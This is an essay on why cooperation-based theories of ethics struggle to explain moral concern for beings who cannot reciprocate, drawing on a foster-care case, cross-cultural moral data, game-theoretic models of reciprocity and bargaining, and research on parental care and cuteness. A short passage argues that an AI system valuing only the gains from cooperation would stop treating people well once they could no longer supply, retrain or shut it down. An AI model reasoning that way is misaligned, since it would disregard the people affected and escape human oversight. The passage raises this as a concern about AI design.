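# Moral concern for beings who cannot reciprocate, and the limits of cooperation-based ethics

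## What cooperation-based ethics claims and whom it leaves out

Cooperation-based ethics is a family of theories that explain or justify moral norms by the gains people make from cooperating. It includes work in biology and anthropology on why humans have moral rules, and social contract theories in philosophy about what rules people would have reason to agree to. These theories easily account for promise-keeping, fair division and the punishment of cheats, because such practices help people do together what they could not do alone. Moral concern for infants, severely disabled people, animals and future generations is harder to account for, because they can give little or nothing back to those who help them.

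Mohamed Bzeek, a foster father in Azusa, California, gave help of this kind. When the Los Angeles Times (2017) profiled him, he was looking after a six-year-old girl with an encephalocele, a malformation in which part of the brain protrudes through an opening in the skull. She was blind and deaf, her arms and legs were paralysed, and she had seizures every day. She slept sitting up so that she would not choke, and Bzeek slept on a second couch next to hers. He had taken her in when she was a month old, after caring for three other children with the same condition, and in more than two decades of fostering he had buried about ten children. The county paid him about $1,700 a month for her care, or a little over two dollars an hour around the clock. "If you do it for money, you're not going to stay for long," he told PBS. Explaining to the newspaper why he cared for her, he said, "She has feelings.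 She has a soul. She's a human being."

The puzzle is why people give such care, and why so many others think it right. The girl was a non-reciprocator, a being who, when it needs help, can neither return a benefit nor punish others for withholding one. Her paediatrician said that she cried to be held when she was in a good mood, and she smiled at the smell of her birthday candles. Her smile could count as a return, but it rewards only someone who already cares about her, so it cannot be what made Bzeek care. He may also have gained other people's esteem. PBS called him something of a local hero, and he and his wife had taught classes on fostering long before that. Reputation may have played some part, though it seems a weak reason to spend years of nights on a couch.

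### Explaining morality and justifying it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes an empirical and a normative sense of the word "morality". In the empirical sense, it refers to facts about people, such as that they feel guilt, sympathy and blame, and judge how others ought to act. In the normative sense, it refers to how people ought to live, whatever they think. An anthropologist can explain why a society honours revenge without believing that revenge is right.

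Explanatory cooperative theories concern morality in the empirical sense, and hold that it exists because it solved problems of cooperation. On this account, people with moral dispositions and rules did better together than people without them, so the dispositions and rules spread through genetic inheritance or through teaching and imitation. Justificatory theories concern morality in the normative sense, and hold that a norm binds people because every party does better with it than without it, a condition philosophers call mutual advantage. Social contract theories in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes have this form.

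Non-reciprocators pose a different difficulty for each kind of theory. An explanatory theorist has to explain what causes Bzeek's care, and has some room to do so. The care might be a by-product, a trait that exists because it accompanies another trait that natural selection favoured. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some researchers regard the whole human capacity for moral judgment as a by-product of general intelligence. An explanatory theory could therefore be right about where most of morality came from even if some of morality's present content has other causes.

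A justificatory theorist cannot avoid the problem this way, because the history of a feeling does not settle what anyone owes. If norms bind only because they benefit all parties, and the girl can bring no benefit to any arrangement, she has no claim on anybody unless someone else bargains for her. On such a theory she lacks moral status, which means counting morally for one's own sake, whatever one's use to others. The theorist has to accept that result or find a second source of obligation.

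Explaining why people hold a moral view does not by itself justify that view. The encyclopedia entry warns that conclusions about what is right do not follow simply from the science of moral origins. It also raises the possibility, which a cooperative explanation would miss, that people believe they should relieve the suffering of distant strangers partly because they have grasped that pointless suffering is bad. This assumes that there are moral truths to grasp, which philosophers dispute. Popular writing blurs the distinction between explanation and justification. A summary published by ProSocial World (2018) calls morality "always and everywhere a cooperative phenomenon", which is a claim about explanation. Its next sentence adds that everyone agrees cooperating is the right thing to do, which reads more like an endorsement.

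### Morality as cooperation

The Oxford researcher Oliver Scott Curry developed "morality-as-cooperation", one of the most explicit explanatory theories. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) defines morality as the biological and cultural solutions to the problems of cooperation that recur in human social life. Cooperation here means a non-zero-sum interaction, one from which both sides can gain. Game theory, the mathematical study of such interactions, distinguishes several types, so Curry and his co-authors expect several kinds of morality. They list seven and predict that people in every culture will regard the behaviour matching each one as good. The last two columns of the table give their results from 60 societies.

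| Problem of cooperation | Matching morality | Approving passages | Societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating resources to kin | Family values | 214 | 47 |
| Coordinating to mutual advantage | Group loyalty | 127 | 44 |
| Social exchange | Reciprocity | 151 | 43 |
| Contests: displays of strength | Bravery | 101 | 32 |
| Contests: displays of submission | Respect for superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Dividing a disputed resource | Fairness | 17 | 9 |
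| Recognising prior possession | Property rights | 218 | 54 |

Some of these are not what people ordinarily call cooperation. Bravery and deference are included because two rivals for the same food both avoid injury if each shows its strength and the weaker gives way. In exchange, people help those who help in return and stop helping those who do not, which is worthwhile only under certain conditions, such as a good chance of meeting again. Fairness comes from bargaining. One solution that Curry and colleagues cite divides the resource in proportion to each side's power, which gives equal shares when the two are equally strong. They do not discuss a party with no power, but the same rule would give such a party nothing.

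Help to kin works differently from other forms of cooperation. Natural selection favours a gene that makes its bearer help relatives if copies of that gene in the relatives gain more than the bearer loses by helping. A mother who feeds her newborn therefore need not get anything back. Since the theory counts this as cooperation, it covers care for one's own infants by definition, and parental devotion cannot count as evidence against it. Biologists have good reasons to classify kin altruism this way, but doing so does not yet explain care for a stranger's baby. Nor can the argument support a justificatory theory, since a benefit to a gene is not a benefit to the parent who provides the care.

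To test the prediction, Curry and colleagues used a sample of 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of ethnographies. The archive's compilers had drawn the sample from six world regions. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages of cultural data, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and marked whether any of the seven behaviours appeared as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then reviewed the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three discussed their disagreements until they had resolved them all. This produced 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour was considered morally good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia,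 who could admire open theft as a show of dominance, although seven other passages recorded that they approved of respecting property.

No society in the sample condemned any of the seven overall, which is good evidence against the view that any of them is a local peculiarity. It is weaker evidence that all seven are universal, because the researchers found an average of only 4.4 in each society. They attributed much of the shortfall to gaps in the record, since they found more of the seven where the archive held more text. The coding rules were also generous, counting the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Before discussion, the coders agreed only moderately, though they disagreed only about whether a passage expressed approval at all, and one coder never saw approval where another saw disapproval.

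### What the study could not have found

None of the coders' seven categories was for helping someone who cannot help back. Such help went into other categories, if it was coded at all. The codebook gives "caring for a frail relative" as an example of family values, and it lists "helping group members" under group loyalty, with no condition on what the member can do in return. Suppose an ethnographer had written that villagers think it right to feed a paralysed neighbour. A coder would most likely have marked this as group loyalty, and it would have counted as evidence for the theory. Yet the theory explains group loyalty as a coordination game in which everyone involved gains, and the villagers may gain nothing from the neighbour, so the category includes help that the game does not explain.

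The coding probably left out some of the most relevant passages. In a footnote, Curry and colleagues report "ample praise" in the ethnographies for sharing and generosity, and condemnation of stinginess. They often could not code these passages because they could not tell whether the sharing went to kin, friends, group members or people in general. The blind coder had counted many of them as fairness, which is why agreement on that category was so poor. If a society praised giving to people who could never repay, the praise would have been in passages like these. Curry and colleagues also reject the rival moral foundations theory's treatment of care as a separate moral domain, because they think "care" lumps together kinds of helping with different evolutionary roots.

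In a comment printed with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out a further limit of the design. Showing that people moralise cooperation does not show that they moralise nothing else. He offered as counterexamples sexual morality, the treatment of the dead, and hitting, which he thinks people everywhere condemn immediately. Curry and colleagues replied that people judge harm by its context. They condemn it when it breaks cooperation, approve of it when it supports cooperation, as punishment does, and are neutral about it in open competition. A blow to a dying child is hard to place in this scheme. Most people would say it is wrong because of what it does to her, but she is no one's partner or rival, so the theory has to explain the wrong by what the blow does to her family or group.

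Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also commenting, cited the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they think has nothing to do with cooperation and has caused great suffering. The authors answered that people may see the cow as family, a symbol of group identity, an animal that deserves gratitude for what it provides, or a sign of wealth. Any of these could be true. But if a theory allows four cooperative explanations of one taboo, and there is no evidence for choosing among them, it is difficult to refute with any example. The authors say that it remains to be seen whether the theory can explain all moral phenomena, and they accept that some moral beliefs may be by-products with no function.

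### Four ways of failing to reciprocate

Infants cannot reciprocate now, but most will be able to later. An adult could therefore feed a child in the hope of being helped in return about fifteen years later, though there is no guarantee that this will happen. This reasoning does not apply to children who will die young, and it is weak for strangers' children, whose later work will mostly benefit someone else.

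Some severely disabled people will never be able to reciprocate, and Bzeek's foster daughter was one of them. Many other disabled people reciprocate by working, raising children, looking after relatives and holding people who wrong them to account. Bzeek's son Adam has brittle bone disease and dwarfism, and when he was a baby, changing his socks could break his bones. At 19 he weighed about 65 pounds and was studying computer science at college. The puzzle is therefore about the capacity to reciprocate, which a person may have at one time and lack at another, and a diagnosis is a poor guide to whether someone has it.

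*The child who lived* (Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a piece of skull from a Neanderthal child who probably had Down syndrome, with severe hearing loss and attacks of vertigo, and who lived to at least the age of six. The paper argues that the mother must have had help from others and that the child "had no possibility to reciprocate". Some archaeologists doubt that anyone can infer care from damaged bones. Even if the group did help, the helpers may have been relatives, or may have expected the mother to return the favour, so the case does not rule out every kind of repayment.

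Animals benefit people, but rarely as partners to an agreement. An ox pulls a plough because the farmer makes it do so, and a bee pollinates an orchard without knowing that it does. People can get these benefits without offering terms that the animal could accept or refuse. Self-interest gives the farmer a reason to keep the ox fit for work, but not to feed it once it is past working, or to spare an animal whose suffering does him no harm.

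Future people cannot reciprocate because they will live after us. Those born two centuries from now may be richer and more capable than anyone alive today, but they will still be unable to help or harm us. They can pass benefits on to their own successors, as we can with what we inherited. Present people, however, can do them a great deal of harm.

### Agents other than humans

The helpers in these examples are modern humans or Neanderthals, two closely related groups with long childhoods and dense social lives, so the examples don't settle whether concern for those who cannot reciprocate would arise in any population of capable agents. One might expect to find it in minds quite unlike ours if it comes from features of the world that very different learners would all pick up on (the idea behind "natural abstractions"), but there is less reason to expect it elsewhere if it grew out of mammalian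 parenting or gossip in small groups.

The limits of cooperation-based ethics matter because humans could become unable to reciprocate. AI systems now depend on people for chips, electricity, repairs and data, and people can retrain them or shut them down. An AI system that cared only about the gains from cooperation would have reason to treat people well while this lasted. If AI systems came to run their own supply chains and people could no longer interfere with them, people would have little to offer and no way to threaten the systems. The gains from cooperation would then give such a system no reason to keep treating people well.

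## When reciprocity pays, and how it fails

Biologists and game theorists study helping with a model called the donation game, in which a donor can take a loss c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes it as a one-sided variant of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, though both would do better if both cooperated. The recipient makes no choice in that round and gives nothing back. In biological versions, b and c are gains and losses in fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring, but the arithmetic is the same if people learn by copying whoever is doing well.

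Suppose help gives the recipient a benefit b of 10 and takes c, which is 3, from the helper. Two players who each help the other once end up with 7 apiece. A player who accepts help and gives none gets 10, and the helper loses 3. If players meet at random and know nothing about each other, those who never help always do better than those who help. Selection then removes helping from the population, even though everyone would have done better in a population of helpers. Helping can last only if enough of the benefit comes back to the helper or goes to others who carry the helper's genes.

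Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, derived the conditions for several ways this can happen. Three of them require some probability to exceed the ratio of cost to benefit, c/b, which is 0.3 in this example.

| Mechanism | Condition | Meaning of the symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | w is the chance that the same two individuals meet again |
| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b | q is the chance that others know the helper's reputation |
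| Kin selection | r > c/b | r is relatedness, the chance that two individuals share a gene by descent |

### Repayment by the one who was helped

Direct reciprocity means helping someone because that individual is likely to help in return. The biologist Robert Trivers set out the idea in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971) and applied it to animals that clean other species, birds' warning calls and humans. Nowak finds the condition for direct reciprocity by comparing two strategies in a repeated game. A tit-for-tat player helps in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, while a defector never helps.

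After each round the two players meet again with probability w, so they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players each gain b − c per round, for an average total of (b − c)/(1 − w). A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gains b in the first round and nothing after that. Defectors therefore cannot spread among tit-for-tat players if (b − c)/(1 − w) is greater than b, which simplifies to w > c/b. With the numbers above and w at 0.5, a tit-for-tat player gains 14 from playing another, while a defector would gain 10. With w at 0.2, the tit-for-tat player gains only 8.75, which is less than the defector's 10.

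This condition is necessary, but it does not guarantee that cooperation will start. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 3 to each new partner and gets nothing back, so a population of defectors is always stable against a few newcomers. Tit-for-tat players do better than defectors only once they make up more than about 43% of the population when w is 0.5, or about 5% when w is 0.9.

Trivers writes in the abstract of his article that selection can work against "the cheater (non-reciprocator)". That term covers both people who will not repay and people who cannot, and tit-for-tat does not distinguish between them either. If a paralysed man receives help in the first round and gives none in the second, a tit-for-tat player stops helping him, just as she would a cheat. Real people excuse those who cannot help, but in this game excusing him lowers her payoff by 3 each round and never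 raises it.

Some beings who cannot reciprocate could still benefit from rules that evolved for dealing with partners who can. Under tit-for-tat, one accidental refusal sets off a long run of retaliation. A more forgiving rule, generous tit-for-tat, repairs this damage because players still help after a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, which is 0.7 here. Someone who followed it would help the paralysed man in about seven rounds out of ten, as a by-product of forgiveness that is useful with other partners. They could not help much more often, because a deliberate defector already gets 7 a round from such a player, as much as an honest cooperator does.

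Unlike the paralysed man, an infant may be able to return help later. Suppose a carer gives up 3 units of benefit now, and the child makes a single return of 10 after growing up. Suppose the expected return also shrinks by 5% with each year of waiting, since the child may die, move away or not feel grateful. If the return comes after 20 years, the carer can expect 10 × 0.95²⁰, or about 3.6 units, which is more than the carer gave up. If it comes after 25 years, the carer can expect only about 2.8, which is less.

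The carer breaks even at a little over 23 years, but this depends heavily on the assumed rate of loss. At 3% a year the carer could wait 39 years, and at 10% only 11. Direct reciprocity might therefore support some care for infants in a village where most children survive and stay, but very little in a population with high mortality or much migration. A larger return could also make up for a longer delay. After 25 years, the child would need to return only about 10.8. If the recipient can never reciprocate, the direct return to the helper is zero, even if the help is worth a thousand to her instead of ten.

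### Repayment through reputation

Indirect reciprocity means helping someone because others who see it are then more likely to help you. In Nowak's version, cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and they know a person's reputation with probability q. A cooperator who meets another cooperator earns b − c. A defector who meets a cooperator earns b only if the cooperator doesn't know his reputation, so he earns b(1 − q) on average. Cooperators can resist defectors if b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b. In the example, b = 10 and c = 3, so a cooperator earns 7, while a defector earns 5 if q is 1/2 and 8 if q is 1/5.

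Under indirect reciprocity, someone other than the person helped can repay the helper, so it could in principle cover any non-reciprocator. If observers give as much credit for helping a paralysed stranger as for helping anyone else, the helper can expect a return of q × b, which exceeds the cost whenever q is above 0.3. The inequality does not establish whether observers will give that credit.

Under the simplest rule, called image scoring, observers think better of anyone who helps and worse of anyone who refuses, whoever the recipient is. This would protect non-reciprocators very well. But as *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* explains, image scoring is unstable in theory, because cooperation depends on refusing defectors and anyone who refuses one damages their own reputation. Experiments nevertheless find that people reward those who are generous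 to others, so people may be using another rule, such as "standing", under which a person can refuse a known defector without losing reputation.

Standing solves the problem with defectors but creates another for people who cannot help. If observers count a failure to help as a refusal whatever the reason, a paralysed man soon gets a bad reputation, and others can turn him away without harming their own. If observers excuse him because he had no choice, he keeps his good reputation, and anyone who turns him away loses theirs. Able people would get the benefits of cooperation under either practice, so they need some further reason to excuse him, which q > c/b does not provide.

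### Repayment through shared genes

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out how much a relative must gain for selection to favour helping them without repayment. If the helper loses c and a relative with relatedness r gains b, the net effect is rb − c, and selection favours helping when this is above zero. Suppose the relative gains 10 and the helper loses 3. A parent and child have a relatedness of 1/2, so the gain counts as 5 and selection favours helping. The gain counts as only 2.5 for a niece or nephew, whose relatedness is 1/4, and 1.25 for a first cousin, whose relatedness is 1/8, so selection would not favour helping either of them.

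Relatives may also compete with one another, in which case helping must bring a larger benefit relative to its cost to be favoured. *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition* uses a version of Hamilton's rule that subtracts the effect on competitors, which is (b − c) multiplied by the helper's relatedness to them. Suppose a parent helps a child whose success comes at the expense of neighbours. If the parent's relatedness to those neighbours is 0.25, the net gain falls from 2 to 0.25. If it is 0.3, there is a small loss.

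Hamilton's b measures how much help adds to the relative's reproduction, so comfort or relief from pain counts only to the extent that it has that effect. A parent who spends years nursing a dying child gives the child a great deal, but if the child will have no offspring and cannot help other relatives have any, b is zero and so is rb. The rule can explain why parents generally have strong feelings for their children, but it does not by itself predict that these feelings will continue when a child has no prospect of growing up.

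The table shows what a helper who gives up 3 can expect in each of the four groups of non-reciprocators. It leaves out reputation, which could add from 0 to 10 in any row, depending on how many people know about the help and whether they approve.

| Recipient | Direct return | Return through kinship |
|---|---|---|
| Infant | 3.6 after 20 years, 2.8 after 25 | 5 for one's own child, 2.5 for a niece or nephew, 0 for a stranger's child |
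| Person who will never be able to reciprocate | 0 | At most 5, and 0 if the help cannot lead to more surviving relatives |
| Animal that gives nothing in exchange | 0 | 0 |
| Person born in two centuries | 0 | Less than 0.1 for a single descendant |

The last figure is so low because relatedness halves with every generation, and two centuries span seven or eight generations. An act that benefited many descendants at once would return more. Mohamed Bzeek's foster daughter belongs in the second row, with zeros in both columns, because she was not related to him and could not repay him.

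In Nowak's remaining two rules, help does not depend on what the recipient does. In network reciprocity, helpers do well because they live next to other helpers, provided that b/c is greater than the average number of neighbours. That allows three neighbours in this example. In group selection, groups of helpers grow and divide faster than groups of defectors, provided that b/c is greater than 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups. A non-reciprocator living among such helpers would receive help like everyone else. But her effect on the payoffs would be the same as a defector's, since she takes from her neighbours and adds nothing to what they or the group produce. Such a population can support a few people like her, but helping them brings no advantage in these models.

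### How the weaker party's share disappears

The donation game has a fixed cost and benefit, so it leaves out negotiation. Two parties who need each other also have to agree on how to divide what they make, and the division depends on what each would get without an agreement, which game theorists call the disagreement point. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution based on a few general requirements, among them that the parties waste nothing and that parties in identical positions get equal shares. His solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points.

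Suppose a farmer and a labourer can together bring in a harvest worth 100, and each values money in direct proportion to its amount. Alone, the farmer can make d and the labourer nothing. If the labourer's share is y, the farmer gains 100 − y − d from the agreement and the labourer gains y. The product of these gains is largest when y is (100 − d)/2, so each receives what he could have made alone plus half of what the agreement adds.

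| Farmer's disagreement point | Added by the agreement | Farmer's share | Labourer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The labourer works equally hard in all three cases, but the farmer's alternative changes, perhaps because he has bought a machine that can do most of the harvesting and then a better one that can do all of it. Unlike the labourer, a farmer who would lose little if talks broke down can hold out for better terms. People can thus become unable to reciprocate without becoming any less capable, because someone else stops needing what they offer. Humans would be in the labourer's position if AI systems could produce on their own everything they now produce with human help.

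The exact shares depend on the theory of bargaining. The later Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same figures as Nash's in this example. Some models in which equally patient parties take turns making offers give the labourer 20 instead of 10 in the middle case, because in those models the farmer's alternative only sets a minimum for his share. All these theories give the labourer nothing when the farmer can make 100 alone.

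The power to do harm can take the place of the power to produce. If the farmer could make 100 alone, but the labourer could credibly threaten to destroy 40 of the crop unless they reached an agreement, the farmer's disagreement point would fall to 60 and the labourer's share would rise from nothing to 20. A non-reciprocator has neither power, so self-interested people will offer her nothing. David Hume similarly held that justice does not bind us towards creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment.

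### Protection by proxy

Many people who cannot bargain still do well because someone who can bargain cares about them. Suppose the labourer has a severely disabled daughter whose care costs 20. When the farmer can make nothing alone, the labourer earns 50 and can easily pay for her care. The farmer never deals with the daughter and need not care about her.

Her father's bargaining position also protects her from harm. Suppose the farmer could gain 15 by diverting the stream that supplies her water, and that her father would stop working for him if he did. At first the farmer would lose the 50 he gains from their agreement, so he leaves the stream alone. Once he can make 80 without her father, the agreement is worth only 10 to him, and he gains more by diverting the stream. By then her father earns 10, which covers half the cost of her care. He still has some bargaining power and cares about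 her as much as ever, but he can no longer protect her.

Protection by proxy covers only those whom somebody with power happens to care about. It protects a dog with an owner better than a stray, and a child with living parents better than an orphan. People born in perhaps the next two generations have parents or grandparents alive today, but hardly anyone alive today will know later generations as individuals. A proxy may also misjudge what the dependent needs, or want something different for her.

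Protection of this kind also does not amount to moral status. If the farmer's only reason to spare the daughter is his agreement with her father, then harming her wrongs only the father, and after the father's death it wrongs no one. Most people would say that it wrongs her whether or not her father is alive.

Bargaining theory takes what people want as given, so it can show what the father's care does for his daughter but cannot explain why he cares. Payment only moves the problem to someone else. Los Angeles County paid Bzeek to look after his foster daughter, but its officials and taxpayers then needed a reason to spend money on a girl who would never repay them. Someone in such a chain must either expect to gain in another way, such as through reputation, or care about her without expecting to gain. Such care may be an extension of parental feeling, or a way of passing on help they once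 received. The motive affects how long the help would last. Someone who helps only to be well thought of has no reason to continue once nobody is watching or he no longer needs anyone's good opinion, whereas a person moved by something like parental feeling might carry on.

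## Care for the helpless as an extension of parental care

Parents often keep caring for a child who will never grow up, although by Hamilton's rule selection would not favour such care. They can do so because they respond to sights and sounds that a dying child still presents, such as a small body, a round face or a cry, rather than calculating the child's chances of reproducing.

The offspring-care account of altruism extends this point to people outside the family. Kin selection favours adults who care for dependent young. Adults cannot perceive relatedness directly, so they recognise the young by outward cues. Strangers' children, sick adults and some animals show many of the same cues, so adults feel drawn to care for them too. On this account, Mohamed Bzeek's devotion to his foster daughter was parental care triggered by someone else's child. Biologists call such a by-product a misfire,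 meaning that a trait responds to something it did not evolve to deal with.

### Why the cues are imprecise

A carer who helps every young animal that shows the right cues will waste some of her help on strangers' young. Whether she still benefits overall depends on how often she meets them and how much difference her help makes. Suppose that helping reduces her own reproduction by 3, as in the earlier examples, and increases the young animal's by b. If a fraction p of the young she meets are her own, and the rest are unrelated to her, helping them all returns pb/2 on average. That exceeds her loss when p is greater than 6/b. If b is 10, more than 60% of the young must be hers. If the young would die without help and b is 100, the threshold falls to 6%.

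She would do even better by helping only her own young, provided she could identify them reliably. If she mistakes her own child for a stranger's and turns it away when b is 100, she loses 47, as much as she would waste by helping nearly 16 strangers' children. Selection can therefore favour a loose rule even in an animal that gains nothing from helping strangers. From the same arithmetic, we might expect adults to be least choosy in emergencies.

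Sheep and rats fit this reasoning. Lambs can walk soon after birth and mix with others in the flock, and a ewe quickly learns the smell of her own lamb and butts other lambs away. Rat pups cannot leave the nest, so a mother rat seldom meets pups other than her own, and she will readily retrieve another mother's pup if an experimenter puts one near her.

The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues in *Mothers and Others* (2009) that our ancestors could not have raised children without help from grandmothers, fathers, older siblings and others. She estimates that raising a child to independence takes about 13 million calories, far more than a foraging mother could supply alone. Chimpanzee mothers, by contrast, rarely let anyone else hold a newborn. In human groups, infants who could engage adults other than their parents had a better chance of surviving, and those adults had reason to respond.

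If Hrdy is right, the response to infants should be widespread among people without children. Her argument does not show that this response began as unrewarded kindness, since many of the helpers were relatives and others could expect help with their own children. But once everyone in a group feels drawn to infants, an infant with no relatives in the group can also attract care.

### From retrieving pups to rescuing strangers

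The psychologist Stephanie Preston developed the offspring-care account from research on how rodents and monkeys care for their young. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* describes the brain system involved, which includes the amygdala, the orbitofrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens, along with dopamine and oxytocin. Inexperienced rodents tend to avoid newborn pups. Giving birth makes them approach pups instead, and repeated exposure to pups can have the same effect, even in males and in females that have never mated. These animals will then retrieve and protect young that are not theirs.

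Preston proposes that the same system moves people to run into burning buildings or icy water for a stranger. This would explain why rescuers often act before weighing the danger, as a parent would. However, brain activity in this system during both childcare and rescue does not show that one developed from the other, because the system largely overlaps with the one that handles reward and motivation in general. Observations of rodents helping adults are also difficult to interpret. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, note that a rodent that frees a trapped companion may only be trying to stop the alarm the companion is causing it.

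Adoption across species is better evidence that parental care can extend beyond an animal's own offspring, because neither kinship nor likely repayment can explain it. In 2014, researchers in French Polynesia found a bottlenose dolphin looking after what appeared to be a young melon-headed whale. She already had a calf, and the adopted one stayed with her for nearly three years. In Brazil, wild capuchin monkeys took in and nursed an infant marmoset, which belongs to a much smaller species. These rare cases show that an animal can care for a helpless outsider without having moral ideas, but because they involve infants, they provide little evidence about care for sick adults.

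### Infant features

In 1943 the ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed a list of the features that make people want to look after a child, which he called the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema. It included a relatively large head, a domed forehead, large eyes below the middle of the skull, short thick limbs, a rounded body, soft skin and chubby cheeks. Lorenz relied on his own visual impressions and took no measurements. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) points out that people often misread his famous drawing as a comparison of young and adult animals. Apart from the human pair, it compares adult animals that people find lovable with adult animals that they do not.

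Melanie Glocker and colleagues tested the idea in 2009 by altering photographs of real infants. They gave each infant a wider face, a larger forehead, bigger eyes and a smaller nose and mouth in one version, and made the opposite changes in another. The 122 students who rated the photographs found the first version cuter and said they felt more motivated to look after the child. The students gave up nothing by saying so, and the experiment did not measure whether they would have done anything for the child.

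People also respond to infant-like features in other species. In *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014) made similar changes to pictures of humans, dogs and cats. Children aged three to six looked longer at the more infant-like version in all three species. *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies* reports an experiment in which people judged a baby less cute after looking at either cute babies or cute puppies, which suggests that people use a common standard for both.

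People seem to judge whether an animal looks infantile by human proportions. In Borgi and colleagues' unaltered pictures, eye width was 19% of face width in human infants and 17% in human adults, but 15% in kittens and 16% in adult cats. Someone who wants to look after a cat because of its large eyes is therefore responding to a sign of infancy in humans but not in cats, as one would expect if parental care were misfiring.

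Kawaguchi and Waller also question whether the response to infant faces is innate and whether other animals share it. Infants of three and six months look longer at adult faces than at infant ones, and studies disagree about whether a preference for infants appears by the age of ten or only in adolescence. No one has shown that these facial proportions affect other animals. Chimpanzees look longer at infants than at adults, but much of the difference disappears when experimenters remove the infants' distinctive colouring. Strong sensitivity to infant faces may be unique to humans, which would fit Hrdy's view that human infants depended on many adults.

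Cuteness is also a poor guide to need. People judge cuter infants to be healthier, and they can respond less favourably to faces that show signs of low weight, premature birth or a disorder. Kawaguchi and Waller cite a study in which premature infants whom nurses rated as more attractive did better in hospital. A response that helps parents direct care to children likely to survive would favour healthy babies over those who need help most. Bzeek's foster daughter had a malformed skull, so infant features alone are unlikely to explain his care. Her cries and her need to be held may have mattered more. Adults in pain can also show distress, even though they don't look like babies.

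### Whether nurturance or similarity drives empathy

The psychologist Daniel Batson thinks that concern for strangers comes from parental nurturance. He suggests that humans came to recognise even subtle needs in others, that tender feelings became part of parental care, and that our intelligence lets us extend those feelings beyond our own children. Another explanation is that people see themselves in strangers. Batson's explanation predicts more concern for a puppy than this one does, because a puppy plainly needs looking after but is very unlike the person looking at it.

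Batson and colleagues tested this in 2005 by asking students to read about a patient recovering from a broken leg. The patient was either a fellow student, a small child, an adult dog or a puppy. Participants reported more empathy for the child, the dog and the puppy than for the fellow student, even though the fellow student was the most similar to them.

Jack Levin, Arnold Arluke and Leslie Irvine found a similar result in 2017, when they gave 256 students an invented news report of a brutal beating. The students felt less empathy for an adult human victim than for a child, a puppy or a grown dog. The victim's age made a difference for humans but not for dogs, perhaps because people regard a dog of any age as dependent. Both experiments relied on what students reported feeling, and the students may also have thought an adult could cope better. Even so, the results are hard to explain if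 empathy depends mainly on similarity.

Empathy of this kind can also outweigh concerns about repayment and fairness. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* reports that people who feel it cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a partner who has already defected, and give more to the person they feel for even when this harms the group and their own reputation. In a 1995 experiment by Batson, students heard about a fatally ill ten-year-old girl and could move her up a waiting list for treatment, ahead of children whose need was greater. Of those who had tried to imagine how she felt, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those who had tried to stay objective. Empathy led students to help a child who could not repay them, but also to neglect others in the same position whom they had not heard about.

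### What the account predicts about who gets help

If cues such as an infant-like face or a cry set off concern, it should be strongest for an individual who is nearby, visibly in distress and infant-like. It should be weaker for animals that look nothing like human infants, and for people who will live two centuries from now, whom no one alive can see or hear and can only imagine. It also should not grow in proportion to the number in need, because a hungry child's face is no more appealing when a thousand other children are hungry too.

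Attitudes to animals broadly fit the offspring-care account. *Pet Face* cites research finding that people prefer animals they consider cute. Powell, Mikhalevich and Buchanan (2021), in *How the Moral Community Evolves*, describe a tendency to give lower moral status to beings that arouse disgust or fear, or that seem less attractive, less similar or less individual. Only part of this supports the account, though. People may recoil from rats and maggots because such animals can carry disease, in which case they would neglect them even if parental feeling had evolved differently.

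In a well-known 2007 study, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people five dollars for completing a survey and then invited them to donate some of it to a children's charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions gave $1.14. People who read about Rokia and also saw the statistics gave $1.43, so learning about the larger need seemed to reduce their generosity towards her.

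Later research found a much smaller effect. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results in 2016 and found an overall correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, or about a quarter of one percent of the variation. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the comparison with about a thousand people and found no difference in donations. Lee and Feeley's results do give the offspring-care account some support, because the effect was clearest for a photograph of a single poor child, which combines infant features with visible need. Identification may affect what people feel more than what they give. Since donations show at most a slight preference for identified victims, the account needs better evidence to explain how people distribute help in practice.

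### Buchanan and Powell's objections

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Buchanan and Powell argue that by-products of this kind cannot explain what they call inclusivist morality, which grants moral status to beings regardless of their group membership or their power to help or harm others. Their examples include human rights, laws against cruelty to animals and public spending on people with severe disabilities.

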